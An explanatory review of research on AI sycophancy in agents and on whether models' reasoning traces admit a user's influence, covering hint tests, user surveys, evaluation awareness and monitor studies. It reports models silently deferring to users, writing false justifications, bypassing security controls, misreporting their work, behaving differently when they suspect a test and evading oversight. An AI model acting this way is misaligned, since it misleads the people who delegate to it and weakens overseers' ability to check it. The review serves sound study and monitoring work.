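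That figure counts attempts to get round controls, which an agent may make without deferring to anyone's opinion, so it is not a sycophancy rate for agents and cannot be compared with the 9%. The two figures also use different units. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can involve a great many, so a very low rate per completion can correspond to a much higher rate per task.

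A further difficulty with tests before release is that models increasingly recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's reporting on Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it believed it was being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded that this belief had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

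The percentages don't show whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, and as cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. If a model flatters people less when it suspects a test, the audit will make it look less sycophantic than it is in use. Counting sycophancy in ordinary conversations largely avoids this problem, because no researcher staged them.

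### What people who delegate to agents report

Most evidence about agents in use comes from the people who use them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Microsoft Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology, draws on 163,487 posts made between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI tools. The researchers looked for what they call agentic delegation failures, in which an agent departs from the user's expectations about how it should carry out a task. An agent can fail in this sense even if it completes the task, for instance by changing files the user had told it to leave alone. Being unable to do the task does not count.

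The team read posts until they had found 120 that described such failures, and drew up a first list of categories from them. They then used GPT-5.1 to search larger samples for failures the list did not cover. Two of the 23 categories in the final list concern sycophancy. *Agreement bias* means deferring to the user's preference, suggestion or premise when the evidence indicates it is wrong. *Over-positivity* means responding with reflexive agreement, apology or flattery, whether or not the exchange involves a question of fact.

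A classifier run over the whole collection found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Only 90 of the failures (1.4%) were agreement bias, and 89 were over-positivity. In another 1,017, agents kept running without making progress.

The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents in July and August 2026, with very different results. Each participant considered five of the categories. For each, they read a description and a realistic scenario of about 150 words, then said whether they had experienced that failure themselves.

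| Type of failure | Share of failures reported on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Over-positivity | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Too much confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing security controls | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check without doing the real task | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

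Mittal and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people reported a failure on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03 across all 23 categories). For example, agreement bias and the bypassing of security controls make up almost the same share of complaints, but three times as many participants had experienced agreement bias.

### Why complaints are a poor measure

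The most basic problem is that the 1.4% is a share of reported failures, with no count of the tasks that went well, so it can change even when sycophancy does not. Over the 18 months of posts, the share of complaints about agents disregarding instructions or plans fell from about 31% to 21%, while complaints about wasted time and computing rose. If agents get stuck more often, agreement bias will make up a smaller share of complaints even if it is as common as before.

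People also choose what to post. An agent that deletes a database makes a better story than one that goes along with a mediocre suggestion, which may waste only a few minutes of the user's time. The study probably missed some mild complaints too, because the researchers excluded general grumbling such as "the agent is annoying" and set their classifier to avoid false alarms. In a sample they checked by hand, the classifier found about two-thirds of the failures.

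Memory adds a further distortion. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked all 73 participants to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned over-positivity, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. The failures participants recalled unaided did not correlate meaningfully with those they recognised from descriptions.

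Prompting people can also lead them to say yes too easily. The low numbers for some categories are evidence against a general tendency to do this. For example, only one of 14 participants reported a leak of private information. But nobody checked the accounts, so an agent that a participant remembers as wrongly giving way may have been right to do so.

The survey also doesn't give the share of tasks affected, which a delegator would want to know. Suppose an agent wrongly defers to its user in one task out of 50. Someone who assigns it five tasks a day would see the problem about twice a month and would soon answer yes in a survey, even though 98% of the tasks were unaffected. The sample is also small. With a result of 15 out of 17, the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 97%. Those users delegate often, and 45% of the participants worked in software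 engineering, so the result may not hold for people who have just begun to delegate.

Even with these limits, the survey supports the conclusion that wrongful agreement is familiar to people who use agents heavily. Its near absence from complaints is not evidence that it is rare.

### Severe failures seem harder to notice

Participants also rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, Mittal and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two ratings (−0.61), meaning that people tended to expect more trouble noticing the failures they judged more serious. Participants rated bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and misreporting what the agent had done as both serious and hard to notice.

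These ratings are participants' opinions about whether they would notice the failures, and the researchers did not test whether they could. The two judgements may also be linked, because people may regard a failure as serious if they would not see it happen. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who only thought it plausible, and were more willing to delegate again. Experience may have taught them that they could cope, but people can report a failure only if they noticed it, so this group leaves out those who missed one.

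The same selection affects the figures for sycophancy. Participants had more often experienced the kinds of failure they rated as easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46), and Mittal and colleagues suggest that social failures rank high because they are visible in the agent's replies. Users can easily see when an agent flatters them or abandons its position as soon as they object.

An agent can also defer to its user in ways that don't show in its reply. If the manager mentions that she likes a supplier, the agent might search less hard for lawsuits, or leave a bad year out of its summary of the accounts. The reply would contain no compliments, so she would be unlikely to report it as sycophantic, though she could still catch the problem if the agent wrote in its reasoning that her remark had influenced the search.

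## Does the stated reasoning admit the user's influence?

Researchers test whether a reasoning trace mentions a user's influence by introducing an influence themselves, so they know what a faithful trace would have to include.

### How the hint test works

The standard hint test has four steps:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say D.
2. The researcher asks the same question again with a cue added, such as "I think the answer is B".
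3. If the answer changes to B, the researcher counts the model as influenced. Cases where the answer stays at D, or moves to A or C, are left out.
4. For each remaining case, a person or another model reads the trace and judges whether it mentions the cue.

The result is the acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose trace mentions the cue) ÷ (all answers that switched to the cue)

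Suppose a researcher asks 500 questions and 100 answers switch to B. If the reasoning traces for 30 of those 100 answers mention the user's opinion, the acknowledgement rate is 30%. The other 70 traces contain an argument for B and no sign that the user's opinion played a part.

Some switches happen by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. If 10 of the 500 answers would have moved to B without any cue, the user's opinion explains only 90 switches, and the rate among those 90 is 33%.

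A low acknowledgement rate does little harm if the model rarely gives way. A delegator therefore also needs to know how often silent influence occurs across all tasks:

silent influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − acknowledgement rate)

In the example, this is 20% × 70%, or 14% of all questions. A model that gave way on only 4% of questions and never admitted it would score far worse on acknowledgement but mislead its user less often.

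### Early results

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure or a positional pattern in the worked examples' answers. *Lie to Me* reports that these features systematically shifted models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and that the models' explanations never mentioned them.

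Developers later trained models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, by giving them hints to the answer and checking whether their stated reasoning admitted using them. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer.

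When Claude used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The averages combine several kinds of hint, so they don't isolate deference to a person.

The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When Anthropic trained Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard maths and coding problems, Claude acknowledged the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

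In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer. Training that rewards agreement with users could plausibly have the same effect, because it can also reward an answer without rewarding an honest explanation of it.

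### Hints that a model must work out

Anthropic pointed out that its quiz questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that harder tasks might force a model to reveal more. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this idea on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple version of the hint stated a wrong answer in metadata attached to the question. The complex version gave a rule, such as an arithmetic expression, from which the model had to work out the wrong answer. The study used only questions that the model could usually answer correctly without a hint.

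All 11 models followed the simple hint more often than they would have picked the hinted answer without it, and they often didn't mention the hint. The rate of following the hint without mentioning it exceeded the chance level by 3 percentage points in the least affected models and by 38 points in GPT-5.5. With the complex hint, this rate fell close to the chance level for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 followed complex hints fairly often but almost always disclosed doing so.

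This is probably because a model can act on a simple hint in a single pass through its layers, whereas a difficult hint requires intermediate steps that it has to write down. A user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is B", is a simple hint, so the model probably doesn't have to write anything down to follow it. Similarly, an agent that argues at length for a favoured supplier would have to write out the steps of its argument, but not why it chose to argue for that supplier.

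Dhoot and colleagues also used published versions of the OLMo-3 model to trace how training changes disclosure. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about doing so. In its traces, it often reached the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and said it was deferring to the hint. After preference training, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to construct a new argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. If this holds for other models, preference training could make deference rarer but the remaining cases harder to spot. The result comes from one model family and one set of questions.

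### Hints about what a person thinks

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, January 2026) compared a user's opinion with other kinds of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. The study covered 9,154 trials on 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One part of the study used 770 trials to compare seven types of hint.

| Hint | Replies that mentioned it | Answers that followed it |
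|---|---|---|
| A textbook gives the answer | 71.8% | 40.9% |
| An expert marked the answer | 56.4% | 14.5% |
| 87% of people chose the answer | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| A user who is usually correct believes the answer | 43.6% | 45.5% |
| Metadata marks the answer as verified | 40.0% | 15.5% |
| A system message confirms the answer | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| A label gives the answer "high confidence" | 36.4% | 11.8% |

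Models followed the user's belief more often than any other hint, but its lead over the textbook hint was about five trials. According to the paper's abstract, models reported hints that appeal to the user least often, but the paper's figures show lower rates for three other types.

The two columns don't give an acknowledgement rate, because both count all trials, including those where the model ignored the hint. With about 110 trials per hint type, models followed the user's belief about 50 times and mentioned it about 48 times. Those two sets of trials could overlap almost completely or not at all, so the acknowledgement rate could be anywhere from 0% to 96%. The figures show that the user's opinion influences models and often goes unmentioned, but not how often models follow it without mentioning it.

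An opinion can sway a model even when the source has no credibility. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three small open models that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was correct. All three sources shifted answers towards the suggestion. The professor had the largest effect, and the friend and the dog had nearly the same effect. Two of the models moved towards a suggestion even when the prompt said its source was never right, which should have counted against the answer.

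Some of these models openly described their deference. One trace includes the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." This trace is sycophantic but apparently faithful, and anyone who read it would know to ignore the answer. A trace that presents the user's conclusion as the model's own is more troublesome.

### What models report when asked

Mehta's main experiment used only the user's belief and the metadata hint. Under ordinary instructions to think step by step, models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, though Qwen3-235B had very few trials. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced their reasoning. In 99.4% of trials, they said they had noticed one.

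The evidence is too weak to support Mehta's interpretation of the difference as deliberate omission, because the 20.7% again includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product and did not mention a tag pointing to another option. Asked afterwards, it said it had noticed the tag and disregarded it, so its original reasoning had not left out anything that determined the answer.

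The 99.4% is also hard to interpret because the hint was still in the conversation when researchers asked the follow-up question. A model could find it then and report having noticed it earlier. To judge how informative a "yes" is, researchers would need to ask the same question after prompts with no hint.

Noticing a hint also differs from admitting its influence, and the paper's figures don't clearly separate the two. A table of outcomes lists 317 trials in which models followed the hint without mentioning it and then denied it when asked, but the high confirmation rates imply only about 33 denials. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps in many of these trials the model admitted seeing the hint but denied that it had mattered.

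Models admit influence far less often when asked an open question. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a reason to leave out an obvious choice into the model's own reasoning trace. The reason was either plausible, such as pseudo-scientific groups having co-opted Einstein's name, or extreme, such as hatred of humans. The insertions reduced the share of lists containing the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%.

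The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The models gave the inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases when it was plausible, and in 1% to 18% when it was extreme. Otherwise they typically gave a respectable explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

These results suggest that a delegator can't rely on either kind of question as a check. If the manager asks whether her liking for the supplier affected the verdict, the assistant may say yes simply because her remark is in the conversation. If she asks why it approved the supplier, it may give a good reason that played no part in the decision.

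### The cost of forcing disclosure

Mehta also instructed models in advance to check for hints, describe any they found and state whether they would follow them. Mentions of hints rose to 100% in the main experiment and to between 85% and 90% in a later one. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8% against 20.7%).

The instruction had two drawbacks. When the questions contained no hint, the study still recorded a reported hint in 68.2% of 220 trials. When the questions did contain a hint, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that discussing a hint makes it more prominent and therefore more persuasive.

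The figure for false reports may be too high because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint", "metadata" and "notice". If the same search scored the trials without hints, a model that wrote "I notice no hints" would have counted as reporting one. The search could also have inflated the 100%, since almost any reply that obeyed the instruction would contain one of the words.

The fall in accuracy does not depend on this word search, so it is better evidence of harm. However, Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so some of the difference may come from harder questions in one group. A manager who tells her assistant to list everything that might bias it may get a longer list of influences and a worse verdict.

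### What a reader of the answer misses

Many people who delegate work read only the final answer. *Lie to Me*, published in March 2026, compared what models acknowledge in their final answers with what they acknowledge in their reasoning traces. It tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts, or about 29%.

A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers.

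| Model | Traces that mention the hint | Answers that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Average of 12 models | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

Suppose a delegator knows that hints like these sway the assistant 29% of the time, and that it mentions a hint only when swayed by it. If the answer doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint swayed the assistant falls only to 22%. If the trace doesn't mention it either, the chance falls to about 5%. GPT-OSS-120B's answers never mentioned a hint, so the absence of a mention in its answer shouldn't change her estimate.

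Part of the difference that *Lie to Me* describes as systematic suppression could have a simpler explanation. The prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that is little more than a letter doesn't explain the choice. Such a reply leaves the delegator uninformed, whereas a reply that attributes the verdict to the supplier's accounts when it came from her remark would mislead her. The keyword search does not distinguish between the two.

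The 87.5% also overstates how often traces acknowledge an influence, since a trace can mention a hint without acknowledging that it mattered. On the stricter test of whether the reasoning depended on the hint, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the influenced cases as dependent. The hint that the study labels as sycophancy cited a Stanford professor's view, not the user's. The figure for that hint was 53.9%, but a different scoring method put it at 97.3%, and researchers dispute how such traces should be scored.

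Both measures still support reading the trace when a product shows it. Many products show only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out an admission found in the full trace.

### Preferences that an agent finds for itself

In most hint tests, the user states an opinion in the question. An agent may instead discover the user's opinion while working. The manager might never tell her assistant that she likes the supplier, but the assistant could learn this from her emails.

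Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Information about the user's leanings appeared, in identical wording, in either the user's message or a tool's output. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

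The researchers counted a trace as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, so a mention of the preference was not enough. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. Across all cases with a cue, silent tailoring was between 3 and 21 percentage points more common for tool output than for the user's message. Disclosure was lowest for every model when both conditions applied, as when an agent infers the manager's preference from her emails.

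Asking models to be more open had mixed results here too. Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. The difference between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common for preferences in the user's message.

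They also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate how far each answer had been tailored, based on the full transcripts. It would rate a tailored transcript higher than an untailored one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Including the reasoning trace improved detection slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but had no clear effect when the preference came from a tool.

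These questions had no correct answer, so adapting to the user was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers also inserted the tool call themselves, whereas a working agent decides what to look up. The study therefore measures whether models disclose tailoring, and it doesn't show how often agents distort factual work to suit the user.

### Why reasoning can match the answer without admitting the cause

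*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the evidence of hidden influence. The study tested five models that can reason about images, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-Mini, on questions about clock faces, medical images, mathematical figures and photographs of people. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers asked it again with a wrong answer that the user asserted, believed or attributed to others. Three AI judges then labelled the reasoning and the final answer separately as sycophantic or not.

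The labels for reasoning and answers almost always matched. The paper reports an average gap of 1.39 percentage points between the rates of sycophantic reasoning and sycophantic answers, or 0.77 points when the user challenged an answer the model had already given. These averages understate the mismatches because cases in opposite directions partly cancel out. Counted individually, mismatches occurred in 1.0% to 4.8% of responses, depending on the model, and in 0.2% to 2.8% when the user challenged an earlier answer.

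Much of this agreement comes from cases where the model resisted and both labels were negative. But when the user's claim came with the question and the answer adopted it, the judges still found sycophantic reasoning in at least 97% of cases for every model. Acknowledgement rates in hint tests are far lower, such as Anthropic's 25% and 39%.

Both findings can be correct because they come from measuring different things. Islam and colleagues examined whether the reasoning shifted toward the user's view along with the answer. A hint test checks whether the reasoning mentions what caused the shift. In the supplier example, suppose an assistant would have rejected the firm for late deliveries but approves it after the manager says she likes the firm.

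| What the trace contains | Do the labels match? | Does it admit the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| "She trusts this firm, so I will treat the late deliveries as minor" | Yes | Yes |
| "On a second look, the late deliveries are minor" | Yes | No |
| "The late deliveries are a serious problem" | No | No |

If the traces for 30 of 100 such approvals acknowledged the user's influence and the other 70 did not, the labels would match every time and the acknowledgement rate would be 30%.

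Islam and colleagues' data contain many traces like the second. When models gave in to pressure on the clock questions, the change began with a new reading of the image in 86% to 100% of cases. The model would report seeing the hands in a different position and answer accordingly. On the photographs, which tested social stereotypes, the change usually began with a reference to the user's belief. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory because their human annotators often disagreed about where a change began.

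The reasoning in these cases can still affect the answer. In an experiment on the most persistent failures, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the user's claim, while leaving the claim in the prompt. This corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers on the mathematical questions but only 31.4% on the medical images, where the claim seems to have influenced many answers by some route other than the written reasoning.

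In Barez and colleagues' terms, the mathematical traces do well on causal relevance but can fail on completeness. The user's claim changes the reasoning, which changes the answer, but the trace may not mention the claim. Checking only whether the answer follows from the reasoning would not reveal this omission.

Written reasoning can therefore reduce sycophancy and disguise what remains. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen et al., 2026) tested six older models with the cue "I think the answer might be", followed by a wrong answer. On factual and mathematical questions that they had first answered correctly, five of the six adopted the wrong answer less often when they reasoned step by step. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate, for example, fell from 38.3% to 8.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 17.2%.

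Where reasoning made a model more sycophantic, the researchers found calculation errors, invented facts and contradictions that supported the user's answer. On questions of opinion, the traces left out opposing arguments. The length, sentence structure and emotional tone of the traces barely changed, so a reader could not rely on style to spot the problem.

Islam and colleagues' judges could compare each trace with the model's reasoning on the same question before the user expressed a view, which a delegator usually can't do. A manager who sees only "on a second look, the late deliveries are minor" can't tell whether the assistant reconsidered the evidence or deferred to her.

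## How far can faithfulness scores be trusted?

Acknowledgement rates in hint tests have ranged from under 2% to over 90%. Part of that spread comes from real differences between models and between hints, and the rest comes from how researchers define acknowledgement and whether they read the reasoning trace or only a summary.

### The judge changes the score

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 traces from the 12 open-weight models in *Lie to Me*. In every case the model had switched to the hinted answer. The first method searched the trace for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and classified 74.4% of traces as acknowledging the hint. The second added a vote by three AI models on the traces the search had not flagged, which raised the figure to 82.6%. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether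 the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and decided that it had in 69.7% of traces.

The last two methods disagreed far more about some hints than others.

| Hint | Word search plus AI panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the grading system expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
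| An answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the panel method accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the panel method rejected. This suggests that Sonnet is stricter, rather than that the methods differ through random error. In a typical disputed trace, the model notes that a professor suggested B, then writes that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for choosing B.

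Young considers both readings defensible. In the supplier example, the disputed kind of trace would read: "The manager trusts this firm. I checked the accounts independently and reached the same view." The manager could at least see from this that the model had considered her remark, and she could repeat the check without it. But the claim of independence is usually false in Young's data, because the same model chose a different answer without the hint.

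The estimated size of the problem also depends on the method. The professor's opinion changed 2,034 of 5,976 answers (34%). Silent influence therefore affected about 1% of questions when measured by the panel method and 16% when measured by Sonnet.

The scoring method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A company looking for the most candid model could therefore choose differently depending on the method. Young had no human labels to show which method is more accurate. The paper's word-search figures for the individual hints also imply an overall rate of about 82% rather than the reported 74.4%, so the comparison between the other two methods is more reliable.

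### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In reply to Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that even a perfect detector of acknowledgements might measure the wrong thing. A language model computes many things in parallel, and a trace has to compress them into a single sequence of text. A trace that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. The ACL conference published their paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, in July 2026.

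Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the traces behind hint-driven answers did not acknowledge the hint. They then tested whether these traces affected the answers. When they replaced the whole trace with three dots, the answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in the setting with the highest rate. In another test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

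Their most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let x be the plain question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the trace that the model writes for the plain question and cₕ the trace it writes when it sees the hint. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then, averaged over all questions:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

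indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect of the manager's remark in the supplier case, a researcher would add the remark but keep the reasoning that the assistant wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher would delete the remark but keep the reasoning that the assistant wrote after reading it. If approval is still more likely than with neither the remark nor that reasoning, the remark affects the decision through the reasoning.

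When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, although the traces did not acknowledge the professor. The indirect effect was often about as large as the direct effect. When the hint was metadata that contained the answer, the effect was mostly direct.

This is good evidence that many silent traces affect the answer. It agrees with the experiment in which Islam and colleagues corrected many sycophantic answers by swapping in the model's earlier reasoning. But both results show only that the trace affects the answer, not that it is complete. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that missing hint words do not prove a trace unfaithful. A manager who wants to know whether her remark mattered can't rely on an incomplete trace any more than on a false one, because it may leave out the remark's influence.

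They also suggest, on weaker evidence, that models leave hints out because they have too little room to write. They had each model answer every question 128 times, then estimated the chance that at least one of k hint-following traces would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance approached 90% at k = 16 in Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% in the other two small models. The procedure gave the models more attempts without lengthening their traces, and a delegator normally gets only one trace. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one mention.

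*Lie to Me* found no consistent relationship between how much models write and how much they acknowledge. If space were the main constraint, models that write more should acknowledge more. OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words), and Sonnet scored it at 56.9%. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote the shortest, with a median of 827, and scored 73.1%.

The judge was unreliable in this study too. Compared with the researchers' own labels, it found only 31% of the genuine acknowledgements, and only 36% of those it reported were genuine. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

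### Planting errors in the reasoning

Researchers can also avoid judging what a trace admits by damaging the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Saffarini presented such a test at ICML 2026 in *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, covering 11 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Saffarini took each model's own reasoning on 30 problems and damaged it by adding an arithmetic error, reversing a piece of logic, swapping a fact or deleting a step. The model then had to give both the answer that followed from the damaged reasoning and a separate answer worked out from scratch.

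Of 1,320 trials, 56.1% met the audit's standard of faithfulness. The newest models scored 67% to 69%, older ones 50% to 59% and the smallest 35% to 42%. In a companion paper on the same data, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini reports that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer in about a fifth of trials. In those trials, the model could repeat the damaged argument on request, but its answer stayed the same.

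A low score on this test isn't always bad for a delegator. Suppose someone puts a wrong debt figure in an assistant's notes on the supplier, and the assistant still reaches the right verdict. The score is low because the notes are a poor guide to the verdict, but the delegator isn't misled. A model that followed every planted error would look perfectly faithful and be easy to mislead. The error's position also matters, because when a trace ends by stating its answer, a model can copy that line and ignore the steps above it. The audit measures whether reasoning drives answers in general. It included no user opinion, so it doesn't test whether the reasoning shows deference to a user.

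Saffarini then asked the models whether a damaged trace contained an error. They detected it in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without one. When the traces used a template with numbered steps, apparent detection rose above 95%, because the models could find the error by matching text. The low detection rates are a reason for caution about having one assistant review another's reasoning. The template result suggests that researchers could easily report a much higher figure by formatting the traces differently.

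In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Zaman and Srivastava. They penalised unfaithful reasoning, then altered models' internal activity to measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning trace. Answers were often independent of the trace, even when it was long and looked strategic. The trace's effect on the answer seems to vary with the model, task and hint, so a result from one setting is weak evidence about another.

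### What a monitor can detect

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that a trace might be useful without being complete. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* treats the trace as a scratchpad. If a model needs the scratchpad to do something complicated, signs of that work should appear there, whether or not the model gives an honest account of its reasoning.

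METR gave a model math problems it had failed in all ten attempts, along with one of 131 clues to the answer. Since the answers were whole numbers that the model had to produce itself, a correct one almost certainly came from the clue. METR used a relaxed standard, counting a trace as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Of 21,272 traces with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, three plausibly failed this standard. Dhoot and colleagues later found a similar contrast between simple and complex clues.

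A stated opinion is a relatively simple clue, and METR confirmed that all the models it tested could use its sycophancy clue, a professor's answer, without writing anything down. Even for such clues, OpenAI's o3 did well as an automated detector. METR gave o3 the problem, the trace and the output, but not the clue, and asked it to decide whether the model had used one. Across all clues, o3 caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the traces written without a clue. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly argues that, for most practical purposes, being able to identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour from its reasoning is enough.

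The manager vetting a supplier would benefit much less, because she usually has neither the full trace nor a detector. The task also made detection easier, because a correct answer stands out when the problem is beyond the model's ability and no working derivation supports it. A short, plausible argument for a supplier looks much the same whether the model based it on the accounts or on her remark. The judge that Gema and colleagues used was far less reliable at spotting tailored answers when the questions had no correct answer.

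False alarms would be a burden too. If her opinion swayed one verdict in 50, a detector with METR's error rates would flag nearly all of those verdicts, but almost two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, and it tuned its detector on examples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the final test. She could build such a system with an open model, whose traces she can read, and a second model to check them.

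The result may not hold for newer models. The news site TNW (2026) reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI describes this as an open research priority.

### Right hints and wrong hints

A replication published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026 repeated Anthropic's hint test on ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight models. Anthropic's system cards had said that such tests no longer worked on recent Claude models because those models rarely used the hints. The replication found that all ten Claude models still used them, though newer ones did so less often than the models in the original study.

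One of the six hints was a user's opinion: "I think the answer is (X) but I'm curious to hear what you think." Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed this opinion when it was wrong, although leaked grading code swayed the model far more. The low rate of deference is encouraging about blunt factual sycophancy in one model, but it leaves researchers few cases in which to check whether the model admits deferring to a user.

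All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a hint they followed when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap need not reflect unfaithfulness, because a model given a correct hint may also reach the answer on its own. But the gap was still 21 points when the judge counted any mention of the hint, and 19 points after the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. The figures for correct hints are noisy because they come only from questions the model had first answered wrongly, often a few dozen per model. An automated research system also ran most of the work under a person's direction.

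Cornish and Rogers independently found a more extreme version of the same pattern in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On 445 logical puzzles, R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints.

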